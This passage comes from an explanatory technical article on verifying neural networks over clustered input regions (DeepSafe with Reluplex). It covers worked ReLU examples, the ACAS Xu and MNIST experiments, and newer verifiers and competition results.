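The assumption would be much easier to defend if inputs from different classes always lay far apart. Let D be the smallest distance between two inputs from different classes. The cluster point nearest the centroid is at most r away from it, since a minimum can't exceed an average. By the triangle inequality, every point in the ball is within 2r of that cluster point, whose true label is ℓ. So if 2r < D, no point in the ball belongs to another class.

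Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured distances of this kind in four image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the L-infinity distance on pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. For the last column, they replaced the training labels with random ones.

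| Dataset | Perturbation size in typical experiments | Between training images | From test to training images | Between training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

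Yang and colleagues first removed a few images that had two different labels, because these would have made the smallest distance between differently labelled images zero. SVHN contained one image twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and Restricted ImageNet contained three images labelled both "cat" and "dog".

They also proved that if the classes themselves are at least 2s apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size s. The measurements therefore suggest that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these datasets at the usual perturbation sizes.

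They offer less support for Hypothesis 1, partly because they use L-infinity distance, whereas DeepSafe uses L1 for MNIST. Two images that are 0.737 apart in L-infinity are at least that far apart in L1, but this bound only covers clusters with r below 0.37. Within that radius, the changes to all 784 pixels can add up to only about a third of the step from black to white in one pixel. The actual L1 separation is probably far larger, but Yang and colleagues did not measure it.

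The more serious problem is that the sampled distance between classes is only an upper limit on the true distance. More data can reduce the sampled distance but never increase it. In the five-point example, the nearest points with different labels are 0.4 and 0.7, yet the classes may well meet at 0.55. The ten-star cluster with a gap in the middle also passes the test using the sampled distance, because 2r is 4.8 and the nearest sampled circle is 5 away from a star. The gap could still contain circles that were not sampled.

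Yang and colleagues state that their theorem concerns whole classes, while their measurements concern samples. They suggest that close pairs of images from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. Their random-label experiment also shows that we can learn little about classes from the typical distance. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones, so most of that distance comes from how thinly the images are scattered.

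Direct evidence from MNIST shows that classes can be closer together than the sampled minimum distance of 0.737. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered test images to look like other digits and showed them to 40 people. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, an automated method succeeded on 37% of 100 images, and editing by hand succeeded on 88% of 50 images. With a limit of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%. So some digits that people assign to different classes are at most 0.3 apart.

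In another experiment, they limited the number of altered pixels instead. The automated method changed the label of 55 images out of 100, and the successful alterations affected 26 pixels on average. A pixel can change by at most 1, so the average L1 distance between these images and their originals was at most 26. An L1 ball of that radius around a digit can easily contain a different digit.

The same experiments produced wrongly certified regions in practice. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under any change up to 0.4. On their 100 automated alterations, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it was based on a label that was wrong for many of the images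 it covered. These regions surrounded single images, but cluster balls around digits could fail in the same way.

Some inputs may not have one true label. If seven people in ten read a scrawl as a 4 and the rest read it as a 9, any classifier will sometimes disagree with its readers. This unavoidable part of the error rate is called the Bayes error. Datasets such as MNIST give each input a single definite label, which can hide such disagreement. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that people may doubt the relevance of Bayes error to these datasets because of their single labels. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculate that uncertainty about classes limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49%. This limit is hard to reconcile with the perfect robust classifier that the sampled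 distances suggest for the same dataset. The figure depends on a model of how the classes are distributed, not a direct measurement of their overlap, but it is a reason to doubt that gaps between samples are gaps between classes.

Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that inputs with different labels are separated when they estimate reliability. They divide the input space into cells narrower than the smallest distance between sampled points with different labels, and count the network as failing throughout any cell that still contains mixed labels. DeepSafe sets the size of a ball from the distances between a cluster's points. Comparing that size with the distance to the nearest point with another label would at least catch balls that are clearly too large.

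### Testing the assumption on held-out points

DeepSafe clusters the test data too and splits every cluster until all its labels agree, so agreement within a finished cluster is not evidence for Hypothesis 1.

A fairer test, which needs neither a network nor a verifier, would set aside some labelled points at random before clustering. One would build the balls from the remaining points, choose which to verify, and only then check the labels of the held-out points inside them. A held-out point whose label differs from its cluster's would be evidence against the assumption that every input in the ball has the same correct label.

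If 300 held-out points fall inside the chosen balls and all have their cluster's label, then we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such inputs have a different label. This figure pools all the balls, so one cluster could have a much higher rate without being detected. For a single ball with five held-out points that all have the cluster's label, the limit is 45%. Reclustering afterwards with all the data would produce new balls, and the result would then be evidence about the method of drawing balls rather than about the new balls themselves.

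Held-out points come from the same source as the training data, but a verifier searches every point in the ball, including inputs that would never occur naturally. Suppose one in a thousand natural inputs in a star ball is truly a circle, and the network labels all of them correctly. A test with 300 held-out points would find no circles 74% of the time. The verifier would still find circles, and they would be its only counterexamples, because the network outputs "star" everywhere else in the ball. Every counterexample would therefore be a false alarm, even though the assumption holds for 99.9% of natural inputs in the ball.

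This limitation matters for MNIST. Its test images are farther from differently labelled training images (0.812) than differently labelled training images are from one another (0.737), so a test of separation on held-out data is reassuring. Yet people saw different digits after changes of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered images, because its makers centred and straightened the digits. More held-out data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

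Deliberately searching a cluster for inputs with a different correct label would be a harder test. The automated method of Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotates and shifts images of other classes, picks the one closest to the original, and copies parts of the difference onto the original. The same search could start from a cluster's centroid and stay within distance r of it, with people judging whether any result has a different label. One clear exception would refute Hypothesis 1 for that ball, but failing to find one would not prove it.

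## How does a verifier check a whole cluster?

For each cluster, DeepSafe gives the verifier the network, the centroid c, the radius r and the cluster's label ℓ. The aim is to prove that ℓ has the highest score everywhere in the ball. Gopinath and colleagues break this into a separate query for each wrong label ℓ′:

does a point x exist with ‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and score(x, ℓ′) ≥ score(x, ℓ)?

The subscript 1 stands for L1 distance. A cluster of handwritten digits needs nine queries, one for each of the other digits. An ACAS Xu cluster needs four, because the aircraft networks have five possible advisories.

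### One query per wrong label

A query is satisfiable if ℓ′ scores at least as high as ℓ at some point in the ball. If there is no such point, the query is unsatisfiable, and the network can't output ℓ′ anywhere in the ball because ℓ always scores higher. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness against ℓ′.

Proving targeted robustness against one label doesn't rule out the other wrong labels. If the network provably never outputs "circle" in a star cluster's ball, it could still output "triangle" there. The region is safe only if the queries for all the wrong labels are unsatisfiable, since ℓ then scores higher than every other label at every point.

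An incomplete set of proofs can still be useful. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a car that recognises traffic lights. It may be tolerable for the car to mistake green for yellow, but mistaking red for green is dangerous, so a developer might settle for a proof that rules out only that mistake.

A satisfiable query shows that the region is unsafe, but the network may not output the queried label anywhere in it. Suppose a point in a star cluster's ball scores 1 for star, 2 for circle and 3 for triangle. The point satisfies the query for circle because circle outscores star, but the network labels it "triangle". To find a point that the network labels "circle", a user can add the condition that circle also scores at least as high as triangle.

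The query uses the scores the network computes before softmax, a final step that turns them into positive numbers adding up to 1. Softmax never changes which of two scores is higher, so the query can leave it out. In ACAS Xu, the lowest score marks the best advisory, so the query must reverse the inequality between the scores.

Gopinath and colleagues run the queries in descending order of the wrong labels' scores at the centroid. The highest-scoring wrong label there seems the most likely to outscore ℓ somewhere nearby, and their verifier, Reluplex, usually solves satisfiable queries faster than unsatisfiable ones. Starting with that label may therefore find an unsafe region early.

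The order is only a guess about which label might overtake the cluster's own. For example, suppose there is a single input x, the centroid is 0 and the radius is 1. Star scores 1 everywhere, circle scores 0.9 everywhere and triangle scores 2x. Circle is the runner-up at the centroid, but its score never reaches star's, while triangle's does at x = 0.5. A bad order can make the check slower but doesn't change any answer, and proving a region safe requires all the queries anyway. The queries are independent, so several computers can run them in parallel.

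### A network small enough to check by hand

The fifteen points from the clustering example form three pure clusters, with stars around (0.5, 0.5), circles around (4.5, 0.5) and more stars around (10.5, 0.5). Each has r = 0.8 in L1 distance. Suppose a network computes these scores for an input (x₁, x₂):

star: 1

circle: 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 14·ReLU(x₁ − 7)

The circle score is 0 up to x₁ = 1, climbs to 24 at x₁ = 7, and then falls by 10 per unit. It exceeds 1 between x₁ = 1.25 and x₁ = 9.3, where the network outputs "circle". All fifteen points get the right label. The circle score is 0 at the first five stars, between 12 and 16 at the circles, and between −16 and −6 at the remaining stars.

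There are only two labels, so the verifier can check each cluster with one query. A ReLU is active for positive inputs and inactive for negative ones.

| Cluster | x₁ in the ball | ReLU(x₁ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ − 7) | Circle score in the ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars around (0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 to 1.3 | can switch | inactive | 0 to 1.2 | Counterexample |
| Circles around (4.5, 0.5) | 3.7 to 5.3 | active | inactive | 10.8 to 17.2 | Safe |
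| Stars around (10.5, 0.5) | 9.7 to 11.3 | active | active | −19 to −3 | Safe |

Neither ReLU can switch inside the second or third ball, so the network is linear on each. The circle score is 4x₁ − 4 in one and 94 − 10x₁ in the other. Comparing the scores at each ball's leftmost and rightmost points is enough to prove that ball safe.

The first ball contains the counterexample (1.27, 0.5). It lies 0.77 from the centroid and has a circle score of 1.08, higher than its star score of 1. Testing the network on the labelled data would not have revealed this error, because the network labels all five stars correctly. Random testing probably wouldn't have either, because the points with x₁ of at least 1.25 make up only about 0.2% of the ball's area.

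At radius 0.7, x₁ can't exceed 1.2 and the circle score can't exceed 0.8, so the ball is safe. It is also safe at any other radius below 0.75.

### How Reluplex searches a ball

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) bases its verifier on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that may violate some of the inequalities and adjusts a few variables at a time until all the inequalities hold or no adjustment can help.

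Most of a cluster query is already linear, including the weighted sums in the network and the comparison of two scores. The L1 ball becomes linear with one extra variable tᵢ for each input:

tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ, tᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ r.

This takes 11 inequalities for the five aircraft inputs and 1,569 for the 784 pixels of a digit.

The ReLUs make the check difficult because each one has two linear cases. Reluplex represents a ReLU with two variables, its input b and its output f, which must satisfy f = max(0, b). Either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. A solver could try every combination of cases, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

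Reluplex puts off choosing between the cases for as long as it can. In the first star cluster, the second ReLU is always inactive, which leaves b = x₁ − 1 and a circle score of 4f. At radius 0.8, a search might go as follows:

1. The search starts at the centroid, where b = −0.5 and f = 0. The circle score is 0, but the query requires at least 1.
2. Simplex raises f to 0.25, which brings the circle score up to 1. Now f no longer equals max(0, b), and Reluplex tolerates this for the moment.
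3. To repair the ReLU, Reluplex raises b to 0.25, which moves x₁ to 1.25.
4. The point (1.25, 0.5) is 0.75 from the centroid, so it is inside the ball. Every constraint holds and the search ends.

The result is a tie between the two labels, which the query counts as a violation. A different sequence of adjustments could have ended at (1.27, 0.5), because the verifier returns the first violation it reaches. The real program starts with all variables set to 0, so its sequence of adjustments would also differ.

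At radius 0.7, step 3 puts x₁ outside the ball. Moving it back to 1.2 lowers b to 0.2 and violates the ReLU constraint again, and lowering f to match reduces the circle score to 0.8. Reluplex counts the attempts to repair each ReLU and splits the problem into two cases once the count reaches five. The circle score is 0 in the inactive case and at most 0.8 in the active case, so it cannot reach 1 and the query is unsatisfiable.

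The solver can also reach this answer without splitting, by deriving tighter limits on the variables. The query's output condition, 4f ≥ 1, means that f is at least 0.25, which fixes the ReLU as active. An active ReLU gives b = f, and therefore x₁ ≥ 1.25. But the ball limits x₁ to 1.2, and this contradiction ends the search.

These savings made a large difference on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries, allowing four hours for each. The solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none of them. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. On harder properties, once Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter limits often fixed all the others.

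Katz and colleagues prove that their procedure is sound and complete, but only for exact arithmetic. Their program uses rounded numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error at regular intervals and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

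### Why small regions are easier

According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the exponential computation required for complete verification depends on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the region. A smaller region has fewer such ReLUs.

Suppose a node adds up five inputs and has the value 2 at the centroid. If each input can change by up to 0.5, the sum ranges from −0.5 to 4.5, and the solver may have to consider both cases of the ReLU. If each can change by only 0.3, the sum ranges from 0.5 to 3.5. The ReLU is then always active, and the solver can replace it with a linear equation.

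Gopinath and colleagues use this by giving Reluplex a lower and an upper limit for every input in the cluster. For an L1 ball, the limits on input i are cᵢ − r and cᵢ + r. Alone, these limits describe a box larger than the ball. In an L1 ball of radius 0.5, the five changes can add up to at most 0.5, so the sum in the example only ranges from 1.5 to 2.5. A solver that uses the L1 constraint when it computes its limits can determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive in some cases where the input limits alone are not enough.

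For images, the input ranges may not help. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and r is 1 or more, each pixel can take any value when the others stay the same. Digits in one cluster usually differ in many pixels, so the average L1 distance is probably above 1. In that case, only the limit on the total change keeps the ball smaller than the whole input space.

Katz and colleagues measured how running time depends on the size of a region. They checked the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network around five points, allowing each input to change by up to δ. The table gives the times in seconds for three of the points, with counterexamples marked "c".

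| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 609 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 24 c | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 239 c | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 135 c | 863 | 14,560 |

At point 5, a tenfold increase in δ made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. It makes sense to try the likeliest wrong label first because finding a counterexample can be much faster than proving that none exists. At point 1, finding one at 0.05 took 24 seconds, while proving that there were none at 0.025 took ten minutes.

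Gopinath and colleagues present clusters as small domains that make verification more scalable. Clusters are small compared with the whole input space, but a ball covering several images can be far larger than the usual neighbourhood of one image. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification* reports that the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in L-infinity distance, well above typical perturbation sizes. When its verifier merged the neighbourhoods of similar images at the input, the resulting region contained so many other inputs that most proofs failed.

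Merging the neighbourhoods partway through the network worked better, because the network's internal values for images of one class tend to become more alike with each layer. This made verification 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the neighbourhoods one by one. But the proofs cover only the original neighbourhoods, not the space between the images, which a cluster ball is meant to include.

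### Clustering in one distance and checking in another

DeepSafe clusters the aircraft data by L2 distance but checks the clusters in L1, because an L2 ball is defined by a sum of squares and Reluplex accepts only linear and piecewise linear constraints. Gopinath and colleagues use r, the average L2 distance from the centroid, as the radius of an L1 ball.

They justify the substitution with the inequality ‖x − c‖₁ ≤ ‖x − c‖₂, which is backwards. The L1 distance is always at least as large as the L2 distance, so the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball and, as they conclude, every counterexample is in the intended region. If the printed inequality were true, the L2 ball would lie inside the L1 ball, and the verifier could return points outside the intended region.

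Gopinath and colleagues point out that a proof then covers only part of the cluster. They don't say how large a part, but the standard volume formulas give the answer. In n dimensions,

volume of the L1 ball = (2r)ⁿ / n!

volume of the L2 ball = πⁿᐟ² rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the five aircraft inputs,

L1: 2⁵ r⁵ / 5! = 32 r⁵ / 120 ≈ 0.267 r⁵

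L2: 8π² r⁵ / 15 ≈ 5.264 r⁵

ratio: 0.267 / 5.264 ≈ 0.051.

A "safe" aircraft cluster is therefore verified over about 5% of the ball that the clustering produced. In two dimensions the figure would be 64%, so a drawing of a diamond inside a circle understates how much of the ball is left unverified.

The two balls touch only at ten points, where a single input changes by the full r. If all five inputs change by the same amount, the L1 ball extends only 0.45r from the centroid. A data point at half the average L2 distance can therefore fall outside the checked region. The share of data left out could be above or below 95%, depending on the directions in which the data vary.

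Reluplex could have covered the cluster's whole L2 ball by checking a larger region. In five dimensions, an L1 ball of radius √5·r contains the L2 ball of radius r, and so does the box that lets each input change by up to r. Their intersection also contains it and needs only linear constraints. If the verifier proved this intersection safe, the L2 ball would be safe too. The search would take longer, and someone would have to discard any counterexample outside the L2 ball.

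### What newer verifiers would change

Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex, started as a new implementation of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces Reluplex with DeepSoI as the default. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU and tries to reduce the total to zero. After step 2 of the earlier search, f was 0.25 when it should have been 0, so the total would be 0.25. Reluplex instead repairs one ReLU at a time and may break others in the process. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex.

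Marabou 2.0 also recomputes the limits on every node each time it splits a case. For networks with up to ten inputs, its parallel mode divides the input ranges by default and searches the parts separately. This would suit the aircraft clusters because more ReLUs are fixed in each smaller part.

Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition but did not enter in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026 propagate linear bounds through the network on graphics processors and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. Such a tool calculates how high a wrong label's score could go relative to the right label's, without having to find a consistent value for every node. It stops if the wrong label's score can't overtake the right one's.

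For the two-input network from the first section, simple bounds give a maximum output of 3, but the true maximum is 2. Splitting on the second ReLU leaves two linear cases, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and neither can exceed 2.

The ACAS Xu networks are still one of the competition's benchmarks, so they offer a rough measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property on 41 of the 45 networks, and it timed out on the other four. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware accounts for some of the gain, and the problems use boxes instead of cluster balls. Still, the results suggest that DeepSafe's limit of 12 hours per aircraft cluster is more than a verifier would need today.

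Case splitting remains necessary even on these small networks. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately simple entrant that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

Progress on larger networks is harder to summarise. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. But some queries on that network change only a single pixel, so answering them doesn't show that a tool could verify a large region. On a benchmark of 60 robustness queries about image classifiers, chosen to include difficult cases, the best tool solved 38. These queries concern small neighbourhoods of single images, and a ball around a cluster of photographs would probably be harder to verify.

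Newer tools also handle more kinds of network. Gopinath and colleagues note that Reluplex limited their experiments to networks with piecewise linear activation functions. Marabou 2.0 supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint, and α,β-CROWN can analyse transformers.

The shape of a cluster's region is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The competition's original specification language, VNN-LIB 1.0, was designed around boxes and unions of boxes, but Marabou's programming interface accepts arbitrary linear constraints, so it can represent an L1 ball directly. The smallest box around the ball would be a poor substitute, because in five dimensions it has 120 times the volume.

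A better workaround is to add a network output that computes the L1 distance from the centroid and require it to be at most r. This takes two ReLUs per input, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). One of the competition's benchmarks, LinearizeNN, uses a similar technique to relate a network's outputs to its inputs.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express linear constraints and non-linear operations, which should be enough to state an L2 ball. That would remove the mismatch of norms, provided the verifier can solve the resulting problem. Competitors' tools handled most of the benchmarks written in the new language but fell back on the old one for constructs they did not recognise.

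An "unsatisfiable" answer is also becoming easier to trust, because Marabou 2.0 can produce a certificate that a separate program checks. The certificate lists the cases that the solver considered and, for each one, a combination of constraints that leads to a contradiction. For the first star cluster at radius 0.7, the inactive case would require 0 ≥ 1. In the active case, the query requires 4x₁ ≥ 5 and the ball requires 4x₁ ≤ 4.8, which together give 5 ≤ 4.8. Anyone can check these contradictions without knowing how the solver found them. Wu and colleagues note that certificates don't yet work with all of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

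The competition does not require such certificates, though its organisers name them as a long-term goal. They do check counterexamples, and in 2026 they tightened the rules. The input must now lie exactly within the specified region. If the network's outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overrule another tool's proof. Rounding alone could determine whether a tie, such as the one at (1.25, 0.5), meets the condition or narrowly misses it.

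## What did the experiments on clusters find?

Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepSafe on two networks, one that produces advisories for unmanned aircraft and one that classifies handwritten digits. Reluplex proved that almost half of the aircraft clusters it checked were safe, but it proved none of the digit clusters safe. Two later projects, on small drones and on car drivers, also used regions with a single label but drew or checked them differently.

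### The aircraft network

ACAS Xu advises a drone on how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Its networks take five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system has one network for each of 45 combinations of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Gopinath and colleagues checked one of these networks.

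This network had 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Label-guided k-means grouped them into 146 single-point clusters and 7,100 larger ones, which held about 375 inputs each on average. Gopinath and colleagues ranked the clusters by density and ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against all four wrong advisories | 18 |
| Safe against some wrong advisories, timeout on the rest | 9 |
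| Timeout on all four | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| No outcome given | 4 |

In the 2017 preprint, Gopinath and colleagues report outcomes for 36 of the 40 clusters and don't explain what happened to the other four. In the abstract of the 2018 conference version, they mention only "many regions which were safe", which doesn't settle the matter. Depending on the outcomes for the missing four, between 45% and 55% of the clusters were safe, and between 15% and 25% had counterexamples.

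At least twelve clusters remained partly or wholly undecided. For nine of them, Reluplex ruled out some wrong advisories, but Gopinath and colleagues don't list those advisories. The omission matters because a proof that the network never outputs "strong left" where it should output "strong right" would be worth more than a proof that it never confuses a weak right turn with a strong one.

Domain experts confirmed the 18 safe clusters, which gives some protection against regions where the network and the cluster have the same wrong label. However, Gopinath and colleagues don't describe how the experts judged a region with infinitely many points. Each proof also covers only about 5% of the cluster's original ball, because of the change from L2 to L1 distance.

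They also appear to misstate the size of the network. They describe 8 hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each, or 2,400 in total, but slides from Stony Brook University list 300 neurons in 6 layers, or 50 per layer. The smaller network has 13,305 parameters, which matches the figure of about 13,000 from the verification competition, while the larger one would have about 635,000. The 300 is probably the total for the whole network, and the 8 may include the input and output layers. The smaller size is therefore the better assumption when using these results to judge what Reluplex could handle in 2017.

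### Which violations count

Gopinath and colleagues showed the networks' developers the six clusters with counterexamples. To find violations that were more likely to be real errors, the developers suggested looking for counterexamples with the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly, so that only the intruder's distance and direction differ.

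The developers' reasons aren't recorded. They may have been sure of the right advisory only at the headings and speeds in their data.

To apply the criterion, Gopinath and colleagues fixed three of the five inputs and searched the remaining two-dimensional slice of each cluster. They did this twice per cluster:

- On the centroid plane, the heading and speeds equal those of the centroid, and the search radius is still r.
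- On the maximum plane, they equal the combination that occurs most often in the cluster. Because this plane may miss the centroid, the radius has to shrink to keep the search inside the cluster.

If r = 1 and the maximum plane is 0.6 from the centroid, Pythagoras' theorem gives a smaller radius of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 on the plane. This is correct for the cluster's L2 ball, but a point 0.8 from the centre of the slice is at least 1.4 from the centroid in L1 distance, so it lies outside the L1 ball that Reluplex searched first. The search on the maximum plane can therefore find violations that the original check could not.

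In two of the six clusters, Reluplex proved that neither plane contained a violation. In the other four, it found counterexamples on one or both planes, and the experts confirmed that these were valid. They added that ACAS Xu is fairly robust and that the errors were "small-range or border cases", too minor to be of much interest.

The result for the two cleared clusters is weaker than it may look, because the original counterexamples still exist and the two planes are an infinitely thin part of a five-dimensional ball. The planes also don't fit the developers' criterion well, because the centroid's heading and speeds are averages and may not match any input in the data. For example, if half the inputs have an intruder speed of 100 and half have 200, the centroid plane is at 150.

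The maximum plane uses values from the data, but so do several other planes. A cluster with three headings, two drone speeds and two intruder speeds could have up to twelve combinations, so checking only the maximum plane would miss up to eleven of them. Checking them all should be feasible, because each search has only two free inputs.

Gopinath and colleagues show four of the confirmed errors. In two, the network advises a strong left turn instead of a strong right one. In another it advises strong right instead of strong left, and in the last it advises strong right when the drone is clear of conflict.

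If an intruder is straight ahead, turning either way may avoid it, and the best advisory can switch from left to right with a tiny change in angle. Near that switch, a strong turn in the wrong direction may do little harm, though it sounds more serious than a border case. This would fit the experts' verdict, but Gopinath and colleagues report no simulation of what would happen if a drone followed the wrong advice.

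### Handwritten digits

The results for MNIST were much worse. Clustering the 60,000 training images by L1 distance gave 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with a single image. Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest, again with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

Reluplex found counterexamples for 88 of the 90 queries, which covered nine wrong labels in each of ten clusters. The two exceptions were in the two densest clusters, where it found no counterexample for the wrong label with the lowest score at the centroid.

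Gopinath and colleagues don't say whether the remaining two queries ended in a proof or a timeout. Either way, the exceptions fit their expectation that a wrong label with a low score at the centroid is less likely to outscore the right one nearby.

Some of the 88 counterexamples may be the same error counted more than once, because a single point satisfies all nine of a cluster's queries if the network gives the cluster's label its lowest score there. Still, each of the ten clusters had at least one violation, so none was safe.

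Gopinath and colleagues converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. They published images of a 1 that the network misclassifies as an 8, a 4 and a 3. They didn't find the results surprising, because MNIST networks were already known to be easy to fool.

The preprint omits the radii of the clusters, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an L1 radius of 20 allows 20 pixels to change from black to white, or 200 pixels to change by 0.1 each. A network that fails such a test could still be robust to the smaller changes that researchers usually check around single images.

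The digit data are also far sparser than the aircraft data. The 2.66 million aircraft inputs are enough to fill a five-dimensional grid with about 19 values per dimension. The 60,000 digit images have 784 pixels each, but are too few to include every black-and-white pattern of just 16 pixels. This probably explains much of why single-point clusters made up 40% of the MNIST clusters and only 2% of the aircraft clusters.

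### Under 1% of the clusters

In both experiments, Reluplex checked only a tiny part of what the clustering produced.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-point clusters | 7,100 | 4,524 |
| Average points in a multi-point cluster | 375 | 12.6 |
| Clusters checked | 40 | 10 |
| Share of multi-point clusters checked | 0.56% | 0.22% |
| Clusters proved fully safe | 18 | 0 |

The 18 safe aircraft clusters are 0.25% of the multi-point clusters for that network. Gopinath and colleagues chose the 40 densest clusters to avoid false alarms, so their results don't justify an estimate of how many of the other 7,060 could be proved safe. If they had drawn the 40 at random, 18 successes would suggest that between 29% and 62% of all the clusters could be proved safe within 12 hours.

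The 40 densest clusters in the aircraft data were probably among the largest. The data has 2,662,704 labelled inputs, which equals 41 × 41 × 1,584, and the lookup table for a related system has 41 values for each of its two angles. The inputs are therefore very likely points on a regular grid, not a sample of real encounters. On an evenly spaced grid in five dimensions, the number of points n in a ball of radius r grows as r⁵, so density, measured as n/r, grows as r⁴. Doubling a cluster's radius then makes it 16 times as dense. The grid may be finer in some places than in others, so this scaling may be only approximate.

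Large clusters with a single label tend to lie where the advice stays the same over a wide area, for example where the intruder is far away and the drone is clear of conflict. Difficult encounters, in which a small change calls for a different turn, would mostly fall in small clusters that Gopinath and colleagues left out.

Pasareanu's *SafeDNN* summarises a later analysis of an ACAS Xu network by some of the same researchers. They ran the network on many inputs, recorded which ReLUs were active for each, and calculated how much of the input space led to each advisory. The network was highly robust where the advisory was clear of conflict, but more vulnerable where it was weak left, strong left or strong right. Gopinath and colleagues don't give the labels of the clusters they checked, but if most of the 40 densest clusters were labelled clear of conflict, the 18 proofs would come from the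 part of the task that the network handles best.

Not all of the bias favours the network, though, because a larger ball is more likely to contain a violation. It is also harder to verify, so smaller clusters might have produced fewer timeouts.

### A random sample of boxes

A random sample exists for a related system, a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) checked its networks in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. Clark Barrett worked on both this study and DeepSafe.

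The prototype looks up its advisories in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for some small aircraft. Irfan and colleagues trained 50 networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up 792 kilobytes. Each network has five hidden layers of 30 neurons, so it has half as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. The networks' advisories match the table's in 94.4% of its states.

Irfan and colleagues group adjacent training points with the same advisory and enclose each group in boxes rather than balls. They take the points one at a time and enlarge an existing box to include the new point, unless the larger box would also take in a point from outside the group. In that case they start a new box. For example, suppose a group consists of stars at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a circle at (1, 1) is outside the group. The first three stars go into one box. Enlarging that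 box to include the fourth star would take in the circle, so the fourth star gets its own box.

Unlike the ball around a k-means cluster, a box can therefore never contain a training point with a different label. The assumption that all inputs in the region share a correct label is also better justified here. For an input between table entries, ACAS sXu uses the nearest entry. If the training points include every table entry in a box, then the entry nearest to any input in the box is also in the box and has the box's advisory. The label is then correct throughout the box, provided the table is taken as correct.

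When the verifier finds a counterexample in a box, Irfan and colleagues split the box into smaller boxes and check each one. They continue until every piece is either proved safe or too small to split again. They count the pieces that are too small as entirely unsafe, then calculate what share of the original volume is safe.

This measure can differ greatly from a verdict of safe or unsafe. In the small network from the previous section, the ball around the first five stars is unsafe because the network errs on 0.2% of its area, but repeated splitting would show that almost 99.8% of the ball is safe.

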